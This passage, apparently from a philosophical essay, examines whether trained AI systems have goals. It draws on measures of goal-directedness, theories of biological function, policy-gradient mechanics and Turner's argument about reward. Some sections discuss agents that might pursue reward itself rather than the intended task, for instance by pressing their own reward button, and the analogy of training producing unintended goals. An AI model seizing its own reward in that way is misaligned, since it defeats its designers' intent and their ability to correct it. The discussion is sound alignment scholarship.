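| Towards the lamp 95% of the time | Left or right at random | 0.49 | 0 |
| Random | Either arrangement | 0 | 0 |

So Scheffler's problem of several goals recurs as a tie whenever the lamp doesn't move. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their measure applies to the situations a policy encounters, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early move takes them to different places.

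They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to get past a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards 0. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge, and computed an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell even though the policies were still optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the actual reward predicted them better.

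The measure does not rule out Bedau's marble. If we treat the direction of rolling as a choice, let the marble start on either side of the bowl, and give the bottom a utility of 1, the marble always takes the better option and gets the maximum score of 0.69. Dennett could dismiss the marble because physics already predicts its behaviour, but this measure compares the goal hypothesis only with random choice. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour better than chance, but a simpler explanation might predict it equally well.

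In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) revive the other old objection with a maze that has no cheese. No route through it is better than any other, so looking for cheese can't be distinguished from wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a policy scores 0 for anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every mouse there is equally directed at cheese. The more natural objection is that 0 is too low for a mouse that is searching hard. Scoring the mouse across many mazes, some with cheese and some without, would largely fix this, as long as searching helps it reach the cheese when there is some.

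Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. Someone has to choose which of these to test. With a second mouse, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the computation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

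That conclusion seems too strong. An observer has to choose the variables, the candidate goals and the range of situations, and a different choice can change the score. But once those are fixed, the observer doesn't get to choose the score of 0.49. An observer can't give a single number for how goal-directed a system is without specifying the goals and the situations.

### Language models

The choice of variables matters especially for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions if the set of utility functions is rich enough. For any text a model produces, some utility function gives its highest score to exactly that text. Testing a model on its own output would therefore reveal very little, so the test has to use some effect the text has on the world.

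Xu and Rivera used a different measure. One version estimates how much more likely a policy is to have come from near-optimal pursuit of a randomly chosen reward than from random choice. Another compares a sparse reward, which depends on only a few situations, with a dense one. They adapted this to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by fine-tuning copies of it on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from the loss on every token, or piece of text, and others from the loss on a single random token. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart using the models' internal activity, even in models fine-tuned on another set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, but Rajcic and Søgaard question the further assumption that the trace amounts to having a goal.

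Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to effort. A weak model may fail at a task that it is fully directed towards, so they compared each model with what its own abilities should have allowed. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance).

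A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement was noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's accuracy at measuring single blocks implied that it could average 17 cm, but it actually averaged 16.5 cm, it would score 0.75.

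Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models most often failed by measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

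The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when building was part of a longer task. These models are now old, and the study left out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

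The study measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one measurement might be weakly directed at the tower, or strongly directed at finishing soon. To find out which, an experimenter could change the task so that careful measuring takes no extra time, for instance by adding a command that returns twenty measurements at once, and see whether the model uses it.

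## Purpose as what a thing was selected for

A heart that has stopped beating is still for pumping blood, though nobody could tell that by watching it. To explain such cases, many philosophers look at how a thing came to be there. Larry Wright gave this idea its best-known form in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later work as a refinement of it. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if:

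1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Noses hold up glasses, but people don't have noses for that reason. The analysis also fits Aristotle's example of teeth. Animals have sharp front teeth because those teeth cut food.

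It also covers artefacts. *Further Notes on Functions* (Grim, 1977) quotes Wright's example of a dashboard button that works a car's windscreen washer. Wright held that working the washer is the button's function even if the washer was defective when it left the factory and nobody ever repairs it. That seems right, but it fits awkwardly with the first condition, since a button that has never worked the washer can hardly be there because it does.

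### The leaking hose

The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected to the analysis with a case that Butlin (2022) retells in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A gas hose leaks, and the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is still there because it poisons the repairers, and the poisoning is a consequence of the leak, so the case meets both conditions. But nobody thinks the leak is *for* poisoning people. Similarly, a software fault that stops a program from recording errors may survive for years because it keeps anyone from noticing it.

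Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function is stricter about history. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly defines it, a thing has the proper function F if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of something whose own function is to bring about F, and which normally does so by making things of this kind.

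A heart meets the copying condition because ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped spread the genes that build hearts. An antibody against a new virus has no ancestors that fought that virus, but it has what Millikan calls a derived function, because the immune system has the function of fighting infections by making antibodies. The leak meets neither condition, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned their repairers, and nothing made it in order to poison anyone.

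Millikan insists that her account has nothing in common with Wright's, since they use "because" differently. Wright denied that "because it does Z" is short for "because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan objects that he never explains how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be here now. Her "because" refers only to past events, so it avoids any suggestion of backward causation.

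Defining purpose by history also explains how a thing can have a purpose it fails to fulfill. A diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart because of its ancestry. Mating displays are still mating displays even if most of them fail to attract a mate. But a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar, because it lacks the right history. Millikan argues that accounts based on what a thing can do now have no good way to explain why a diseased heart is subject to a standard it fails to meet.

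One common objection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is explaining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Similarly, gold is the element with atomic number 79, though people recognised it long before anyone knew that.

### Two kinds of "because"

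The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished the proximate causes of an animal's behaviour, which operate during its life, from the ultimate causes, which explain why its species evolved to behave that way. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes were the shortening days and a cold front, acting on the bird's physiology. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects, and those that stayed for the winter would have starved. A biologist can fully understand how day length affects a warbler without knowing why warblers evolved to respond to it.

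Mayr later connected the two with the idea of a genetic program. Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that natural selection "writes" this program over generations, and each organism "reads" it as it develops. Mayr thought this idea finally solved the problem of purpose in biology. Nahas disagrees, arguing that a goal must belong to an agent and that a program does not supply one. The metaphor arguably fits neural networks better than organisms, since training does write the weights and a computer does read them.

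The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction that applies within a single lifetime. A triggering cause makes something happen now, while a structuring cause explains why that kind of trigger has that effect. In an example from Butlin, a bird has learned to eat red pellets. The sight of a red pellet triggers a peck. The structuring cause is that earlier pecks at red pellets produced something good to eat, which linked the sight of them to pecking.

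In a trained network, the input is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary applicant, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage after a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her how the network calculates "550" from about 100,000 numbers describing her. It can also explain that the network calculates this way because its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting the weights to bring its scores closer to human assessors' scores. With other training data, the same starting network might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

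Neither explanation helps Lucie much. She wants to know what about her led to the score, so she needs to understand the mechanism in terms of things like late payments and income. The training history explains why the mechanism exists, and the list of calculations records what it did, but a person could have both and still not know what the network was responding to.

People often blur this distinction when they talk about rewards. Earlier rewards are a structuring cause of the corridor agent's steps to the right, but saying that the agent steps right "for the reward" suggests that an expectation of reward triggers those steps.

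### Why a function is not yet a goal

Animals evolved hunger because those that felt it ate, and those that ate left more offspring. But a hungry person wants food, and rarely thinks of eating as a way to have descendants. People also eat sweeteners that contain no energy and have sex with contraception. These choices make sense if their goals are sweetness, sex and company, rather than leaving as many descendants as possible.

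The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An organism acts on appetites, fears and habits that tended to help its ancestors reproduce, and it need not check or care whether they still help it reproduce.

Millikan would describe the case a little differently. She holds that a conscious purpose has a proper function that matches its content, so a desire for food does have the function of getting food. But hunger led to eating, eating to survival and survival to offspring. Each of these effects helped to explain why hunger spread, so the history of selection gives hunger several functions at once. To find out what a person is after, we have to see what they do when one effect occurs without the next, as when they eat a sweetener that doesn't nourish them.

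The corridor agent's three candidate ends lie on a chain of the same kind, so its history doesn't single out one of them either.

Millikan's account of "normal conditions" shows another gap between functions and goals. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Millikan argues that the only sensible way to say which conditions count is to look at those in which the disposition actually helped mice survive. For the CoinRun agents, the equivalent conditions were levels with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that runs past a coin placed elsewhere is outside its normal conditions, like the mouse under water, and need not be broken. This may describe the mechanism fairly, but nobody could have used it to predict that the agent would run capably to the far wall.

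### How far training resembles evolution

People who worry about AI alignment often use evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured reproduction for hundreds of millions of years and produced humans, who want many other things. Training on an objective might likewise produce systems with goals other than that objective. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two processes are.

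Butlin lists what they share. In both, something has features that can persist or change, it receives inputs from an environment, its outputs affect that environment, and feedback then determines which features survive. In both, people can explain why a feature is there by pointing to what features like it did before. The differences are just as easy to list:

| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
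|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population of organisms | Usually a single network |
| Source of changes | Random mutation | Adjustments calculated to improve the score |
| What feedback depends on | How many offspring an organism leaves | The score for particular outputs or runs |
| What it acts on | Genes, which then help to build a brain | The weights that produce the behaviour |
| Who chose the standard | Nobody | The designers |

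Several of these differences suggest that designers have more control than evolution had. Evolution could affect what people want only through genes, which it selected by the results of whole lives. A training procedure can respond to one bad answer by changing the weights that produced it. Designers can also stop, test the network and change the training data. But close control of behaviour helps only where the behaviour is wrong, and training has nothing to correct in a corridor agent that always reaches the lamp.

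Another difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favour a desire for it, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about training, rewards and tests. The human case is therefore weak evidence about whether such a model could come to want its own reward. It does show that long and powerful selection for one thing can produce creatures that want other things. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out how often training has the same result.

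### What training makes weights for

Even if training doesn't settle what goals a system has, it might still give the system's weights functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it does, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. Configurations that reduced prediction error tended to survive, much as traits that helped organisms reproduce did.

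Goldstein and Levinstein need this claim for an argument about meaning. According to teleosemantic theories, what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. Their examples include a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Tracking the board presumably helped the network predict legal moves. If so, Goldstein and Levinstein can say that the function of that activity is to track the board.

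They consider the objection that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower loss, and answer that this makes no difference to function. That seems right. Function depends on whether a feature is there because of what it did, and a directed process can meet that condition as well as a blind one.

The lack of a population is a more awkward difference, because nothing in a single network reproduces. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of reproduction, so a trait can have a function because what it did helped its bearer last longer than others in a population. But in *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson specifies that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. It isn't obvious that the weights of one network do, because after an update every weight is still there,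 only with a different value. Perhaps the possible values of a weight compete with one another, since the weight can hold only one at a time, but most of those values never exist.

Millikan's derived functions offer an easier way to reach Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion. Engineers built the training procedure to reduce the loss, which it does by producing suitable weights. The weights inherit that function from the procedure, as an antibody inherits its function from the immune system. This holds whether or not the weights form a population.

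Either way, the function may be hard to determine. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Those states helped toads catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander says they represent small, dark, moving things, but someone could equally say they represent flies, since catching flies kept the toads alive. Similarly, the function of a step to the right in the corridor could be to go right or to reach the lamp.

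Goldstein and Levinstein also write that optimisation in both nature and machine learning creates "a clear sense of a goal". In machine learning, that goal is lower loss, which the training process tends towards, but the network itself might have no goals at all. Goldstein and Levinstein seem to accept this, since they leave open whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires.

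### Butlin on rewards and labels

Butlin argues that supervised learning gives a system only functions, while reinforcement learning can also give it goals. He starts from Dretske's theory of action, which has three requirements. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. The bird that eats red pellets satisfies all three.

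AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's condition, which is a problem for his account. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin takes it as obvious that AlexNet isn't an agent. It performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

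Butlin compares AlexNet's training with reinforcement learning to identify what AlexNet's training lacked. Training supplied the correct label for each picture, and AlexNet's answer didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system faces next, and the feedback consists of a reward and that new situation. The system can therefore learn to take an action that earns no immediate reward because it leads to reward later.

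Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. It used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action, the method adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (estimated value of the action just taken)

Here γ is the discount. Suppose the corridor agent learns this way, with γ = 0.9, every estimate starting at 0, and each update correcting the whole error.

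1. On the first run that reaches the lamp, the step from cell 4 earns 1. The error is 1 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for that step becomes 1.
2. On the next run, the step from cell 3 earns nothing, but it leads to a cell where the best action is now worth 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, so its estimate becomes 0.9.
3. Two runs later, this process has reached cell 1, where a step to the right is now worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

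The agent now steps right from cell 1 because that step helps it get a reward three moves later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He proposes that a system is an agent, with goals, if and only if it produces some outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

Under Butlin's conditions, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A program that plans a route using a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. A network that has stopped learning is still an agent if reinforcement learning shaped what it does. A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't one, because its predictions in training never affected its next input. But developers often add reinforcement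 learning afterwards, in which whole answers earn rewards and each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Such a model seems to meet the conditions.

The hardest case for the proposal is a mimic. Someone records what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation, then uses supervised learning to train another network to do the same. The copy may be perfect, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The original's learning process responded to the instrumental value of its actions, while that value explains the mimic's actions only through the training data it copied.

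Suppose one network learns by reinforcement in a single corridor and ends up with a table that has "right" in every cell. Another learns from labelled examples in thousands of corridors and comes to follow the lamp wherever it is. Butlin's account has the odd consequence that only the first network has a goal.

Butlin considers basing agency on the reasoning a system does when it acts, but objects that this wouldn't separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much. The difference could instead be whether a system corrects its course as it acts. The lamp-follower does this when the lamp moves, but AlexNet can't, because it just labels one picture at a time.

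Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard by which a whole system's activity can succeed or fail, and much of the disagreement disappears once this is clear. He explicitly sets aside what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way instead of out of habit. By his standard, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is doing badly at getting reward. That can be true even if nothing in the agent has ever steered it towards coins or reward, so we can't use it to predict where the agent will run next.

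### A network that came about by accident

Millikan asks her readers to imagine that molecules come together by chance and form an exact double of them. The double's heart pumps and its eyes guide it around the room, but on her account neither has a proper function, because neither has the right history. The double can't even have a defective heart, since there is nothing its heart is supposed to do. Many people find this consequence of historical accounts hard to accept. Philosophers also discuss a similar case, the "swampman", a replica of a living adult that emerges by chance from a swamp. Butlin agrees that the swampman wouldn't be an agent at first.

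The equivalent for AI is a file of random numbers that exactly matches the weights of a trained network. Such a match is extremely improbable for a large network, but not for the corridor table. Suppose someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for each of cells 1 to 4. One time in sixteen, all four entries will be "right", and the table will send an agent straight to the lamp. On Millikan's account, those entries are still not *for* reaching the lamp.

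Now suppose that someone fills in a hundred tables by tossing coins, tests them all, and keeps one that works. The table has the same four entries, but the person kept it because it reaches the lamp. On a historical account, that selection is enough to make a difference to the table's purpose, even though nobody has changed any of its entries.

Millikan compares her double to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive competent people. She also says that nothing nearly as complex as her double has ever come about without the right kind of history. In practice, then, complicated purposeful behaviour is a reliable sign that a thing has a function, but the behaviour isn't what gives it that function. In the same way, turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

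Accounts based on what a system does now give the opposite answer. Boorse held that functions are contributions to goals. Roughly, a process is directed at a goal if it is what the goal requires and would have changed as needed in different circumstances. This definition doesn't depend on the past, so the accidental network has whatever goals and functions the trained one has. The philosopher Robert Cummins explained functions as contributions that parts make to what a whole system can do, which also gives the two networks the same functions. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues treats the networks alike too, because it depends on the policy and the situations it encounters.

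The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another group of theories, in which a part has a function if it helps maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The heart of Millikan's double would have a function once it had kept the body alive for a while. Neither network would clearly have one, because working out which way to step does not help maintain the chip or the weights.

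Boorse explained a thing's functions by the contributions it makes, so his side has trouble with things that never do their job. Grim's examples include a crab that lives alone in an aquarium, whose claws are still for warding off attackers, and a deaf white cat, whose ears are still for hearing. Selection history explains both cases easily. It also explains what goes wrong when a hardware fault wipes part of a trained network, because that part no longer does what training shaped it to do. If the same fault hits the accidental network, we can say only that it has become a different network.

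For goals, though, the verdict on the accidental network seems wrong. An exact accidental copy of the agent that plans its route would make the same choices as the trained agent in any corridor. An observer who knew all the weights and could work out what they do would learn nothing more about the copy's future behaviour from finding out where it came from.

Nobody is in that position with a large network, so its history remains useful evidence. Knowing what training rewarded narrows down which mechanisms the network is likely to contain. Ordinary copies of a model share its history, since a downloaded file has its weights only because the original had them. The accidental network could also acquire a history of its own. If a developer tested it against a hundred other networks and kept it because it did best, its weights would from then on be there because of what they do.

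## How a reward signal changes a policy

People who disagree about whether trained systems want reward often disagree first about what reward does during training. Its effect is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a simple family of reinforcement learning methods that developers also use on language models. The policy is a network that scores each possible action in a given situation. The score is called a logit, and an action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit. With only two actions, equal logits give each a probability of one half. If one logit is higher by 1, that action's probability is about 73%.

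One step of training goes like this:

1. The network turns the situation into probabilities, and the training procedure samples an action from them.
2. The environment or a grader returns a reward.
3. The procedure subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward in that situation. The remainder estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than usual.
4. The procedure works out which small change to the weights would most increase the log-probability of the sampled action. It moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

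As a formula, the change in the weights is

step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(action | situation),

where π is the policy. The reward enters only as a multiplier in the last step, after the network has already acted. It is not among the inputs that the network used to choose the action. The corridor agent happens to see a counter that shows its reward, but the update doesn't depend on that. If someone took the counter off the wall, the procedure would still get the reward from the environment and could train the agent in the same way. Once training stops, only the first step still happens.

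In a task with many steps, the return replaces the single reward. The simplest version of the method scales the update for every move in a run by the same number, the return minus the baseline. Suppose the baseline in the corridor is 0.65. A straight walk to the lamp returns 0.73, so all four of its moves become more probable. A run that doubles back once returns 0.59, so all six of its moves become less probable, including the five steps to the right. The method still works because, over many runs, steps to the right occur more often in runs with higher returns.

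### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent goes right or left with equal probability, and gets 1 for right and 0 for left. If *p* is the probability of going right, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the "right" logit is 1 − *p* when the agent goes right and −*p* when it goes left. Here those are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the reward, less any baseline, gives the push on the "right" logit:

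| Rewards for right and left | Baseline | Push after going right | Push after going left | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the average push at 0.25. The extra 10 pushes the logit up by 5 when the agent goes right and down by 5 when it goes left, and these pushes cancel on average because the two actions are equally likely. They also cancel at other probabilities and with more actions, because the probabilities add up to 1. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

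The baseline strongly affects individual updates. Without one, an agent that gets 10 for going left becomes much more likely to go left again, although left is the worse choice. Only the average update over many tries favours right. With a baseline of 10.5, every try produces exactly the average update. With a step size of 1, a single update raises the "right" logit by 0.25 and lowers the "left" logit by 0.25, which takes the probability of going right from 0.5 to about 0.62.

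The average push is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the rewards, where *p* is the probability that the agent goes right. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) falls to 0.09 when the agent goes right 90% of the time, and to about 0.01 at 99%. An agent that never goes left gets no push from the reward for going left, however large that reward is.

### What the size of a reward means

The sum with the extra 10 shows that, for a single choice, only differences between rewards matter. Rewards of −9 and −10 would train an agent just as well, on average, as rewards of 1 and 0, so it is a mistake to think of an agent given the first pair as punished and an agent given the second as pleased.

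Reward may still measure value, because utility functions have the same property. In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which option is better. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, extend the point to reward. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, only as part of a whole set of rewards that expresses preferences. So we would expect the same invariance whether reward is a measure of value or just a training signal.

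The invariance holds for a constant added to the return of a whole run, but not for one added at every step when the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose every step in the corridor earns an extra 1. Walking straight to the lamp now returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 × 2, or about 4.17, and ends the run. Wandering forever without touching the lamp returns 10, so the extra reward would train the agent to avoid the lamp.

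Multiplying all the rewards by 10 keeps every policy's rank but makes the updates ten times larger, as if someone had raised the step size. If the rewards expressed preferences, those preferences would be unchanged, but the course of training would be quite different.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the word "reward" misleads people about all this. Turner suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater", since updating the network is what the number does. Suppose a trainer presses a button that delivers reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The argument goes roughly as follows:

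1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. The computations that got the rubbish into the bin were mostly about rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up. Nothing guarantees that any were about reward.
3. So training produces a robot whose decisions depend on rubbish.
4. If the robot later learns that it could press the button itself, it has no reason to, because training never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward.

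Turner adds that a clever robot might even have a reason to avoid the button. It could foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would train it to press them instead of picking up rubbish.

This argument combines a prediction with a point about definitions, which is that a number doesn't become what a policy wants just because training uses it as the reward. The point about definitions seems clearly right, since nothing in the update formula requires the policy to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner first wrote that reward is "not an optimization target at all", and later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values.

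Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, even if it doesn't represent reward explicitly. The plate in the corridor is a test for this, because an agent that leaves the lamp for the plate is choosing the reward over the lamp.

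The prediction depends on the second step, about what the system was computing when the reward arrived, because the update formula alone doesn't establish it. If a system in training acts *because* it expects reward, and gets it, the update strengthens that way of deciding as readily as any other. Turner accepts this. For example, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

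Turner defends that step by asking why anyone would single out thoughts about reward. If the robot works in a blue room, it could equally learn to put rubbish in the bin in order to see a blue wall. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a robot trained on many tasks in many rooms would see blue walls in only some of them, while reward would follow success in all of them. Turner similarly concedes that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, while strengthening each task's own habits only narrowly. The essay also left out language models, which read about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that training may well reinforce thoughts about reward in these models.

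Another reason to expect reward-seeking is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest possible return, and a policy that seized the reward button might well have the highest return. Turner replies that such proofs assume the learner tries every action. By the same reasoning, a person whose brain learned from reward would inevitably seek out cocaine, however happy they were without it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and an action it never tries does not contribute to the update.

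This is a good answer for large environments, but in the corridor an agent can try everything, so the proofs may apply. They would guarantee that the agent walks right from every cell, but they wouldn't show whether its goal involves the lamp, the direction or the counter.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Turner was arguing against the usual description of reinforcement learning. The field's standard textbook, which Turner quotes, defines it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal" and treats maximising total reward as the agent's only objective. Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, admits to having believed that trained policies try to maximise reward.

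The textbook's claim is easier to defend if "agent" means the whole learner, including the procedure that updates the policy. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested saying "the algorithm's target" or "the policy's target" instead of "the agent's target", which could mean either. In the choice between right and left, the algorithm's target is expected reward, since the average update moves the policy towards more of it. This doesn't settle what the policy's target is, or whether it has one. The commenter compared this with evolution, where fitness can be the target of natural selection without being the target of any animal.

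This distinction also helps us interpret *Reward is enough*, which is often taken as the opposite of Turner's view. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that the abilities that make up intelligence all serve the single goal of maximising reward. They suggest that we can understand a squirrel's behaviour as maximising something like satiation. To do that well in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb, and remember where it buried its food, so pursuing one goal can produce many abilities.

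This is compatible with Turner's argument if it is only a claim about what training on reward can produce. A squirrel that learned from satiation might want nuts and warmth, and it would still need to see and climb. The two views conflict only if we add that the trained squirrel will choose satiation over everything that used to come with it.

### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis is the claim that people can express any goal as maximising expected total reward. It could be true even if no trained system cared about reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on the meaning of "goals and purposes".

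If a goal is just a fixed way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can give +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do, and −1 otherwise. This works only for a designer who already knows what the agent should do in every situation.

Designers more often have some idea of which policies would be acceptable, and that can be impossible to express with a reward. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms and chooses a red or a blue door in each. The designer wants the two doors to differ in colour and doesn't care which colour comes first. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the current room and the door chosen there. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and *c* and *d* the rewards for red and blue in the second.

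- The acceptable policies, red then blue and blue then red, earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*.
- The unacceptable ones, red twice and blue twice, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*.

Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first pair would have the larger total, so no choice of numbers works. Abel and others proved in 2021 that every finite environment of the usual kind has some set of acceptable policies that no reward of this form can pick out. In the door example, including the colour of the first door in the agent's situation solves the problem, because the reward in the second room can then depend on both doors.

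Bowling and colleagues give the most complete answer. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
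|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, with no way to weigh one against the other |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them | Going fast while staying within an average energy budget |
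| Continuity | Between a better and a worse option, some gamble is exactly as good as a middling one | Some goals with a limit that nothing can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor | Choosing doors of different colours |

The energy budget makes the robot's preferences violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route, which has a speed score of 1 and exactly meets the energy budget, or a fast route, which scores 3 but exceeds the budget by 1 unit. If the robot is certain to make the delivery, the slow route is better because the fast one exceeds the budget. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot makes the delivery or stays at home, which scores 0 and saves 1 unit. With the fast route, the robot averages a speed score of 1.5 and exactly meets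 its budget. With the slow route it averages only 0.5, so the fast route is now better.

When all five conditions hold, the value of an experience *t* followed by a history *h* is

value(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × value(*h*),

where *r* is the reward and γ is a discount that can vary from one experience to another. The preferences fix the rewards except for an overall positive scale. Nobody can add a constant to every step and expect the preferences to stay the same, which fits what happened when every step in the corridor earned an extra 1.

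People disagree about how much these restrictions matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* emphasises the first condition, because it excludes goals whose parts nobody can compare. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, criticises them for treating multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. But many engineering goals seem to fit the five conditions, at least once the agent can remember the relevant past.

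Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for an agent with its own preferences, then adapt it to a designer who supplies rewards to a separate learner. In the second case, the theorem shows when the designer's goal can be written as a reward, but not whether a network trained on that reward will share the goal.

### Systems that choose by predicted reward

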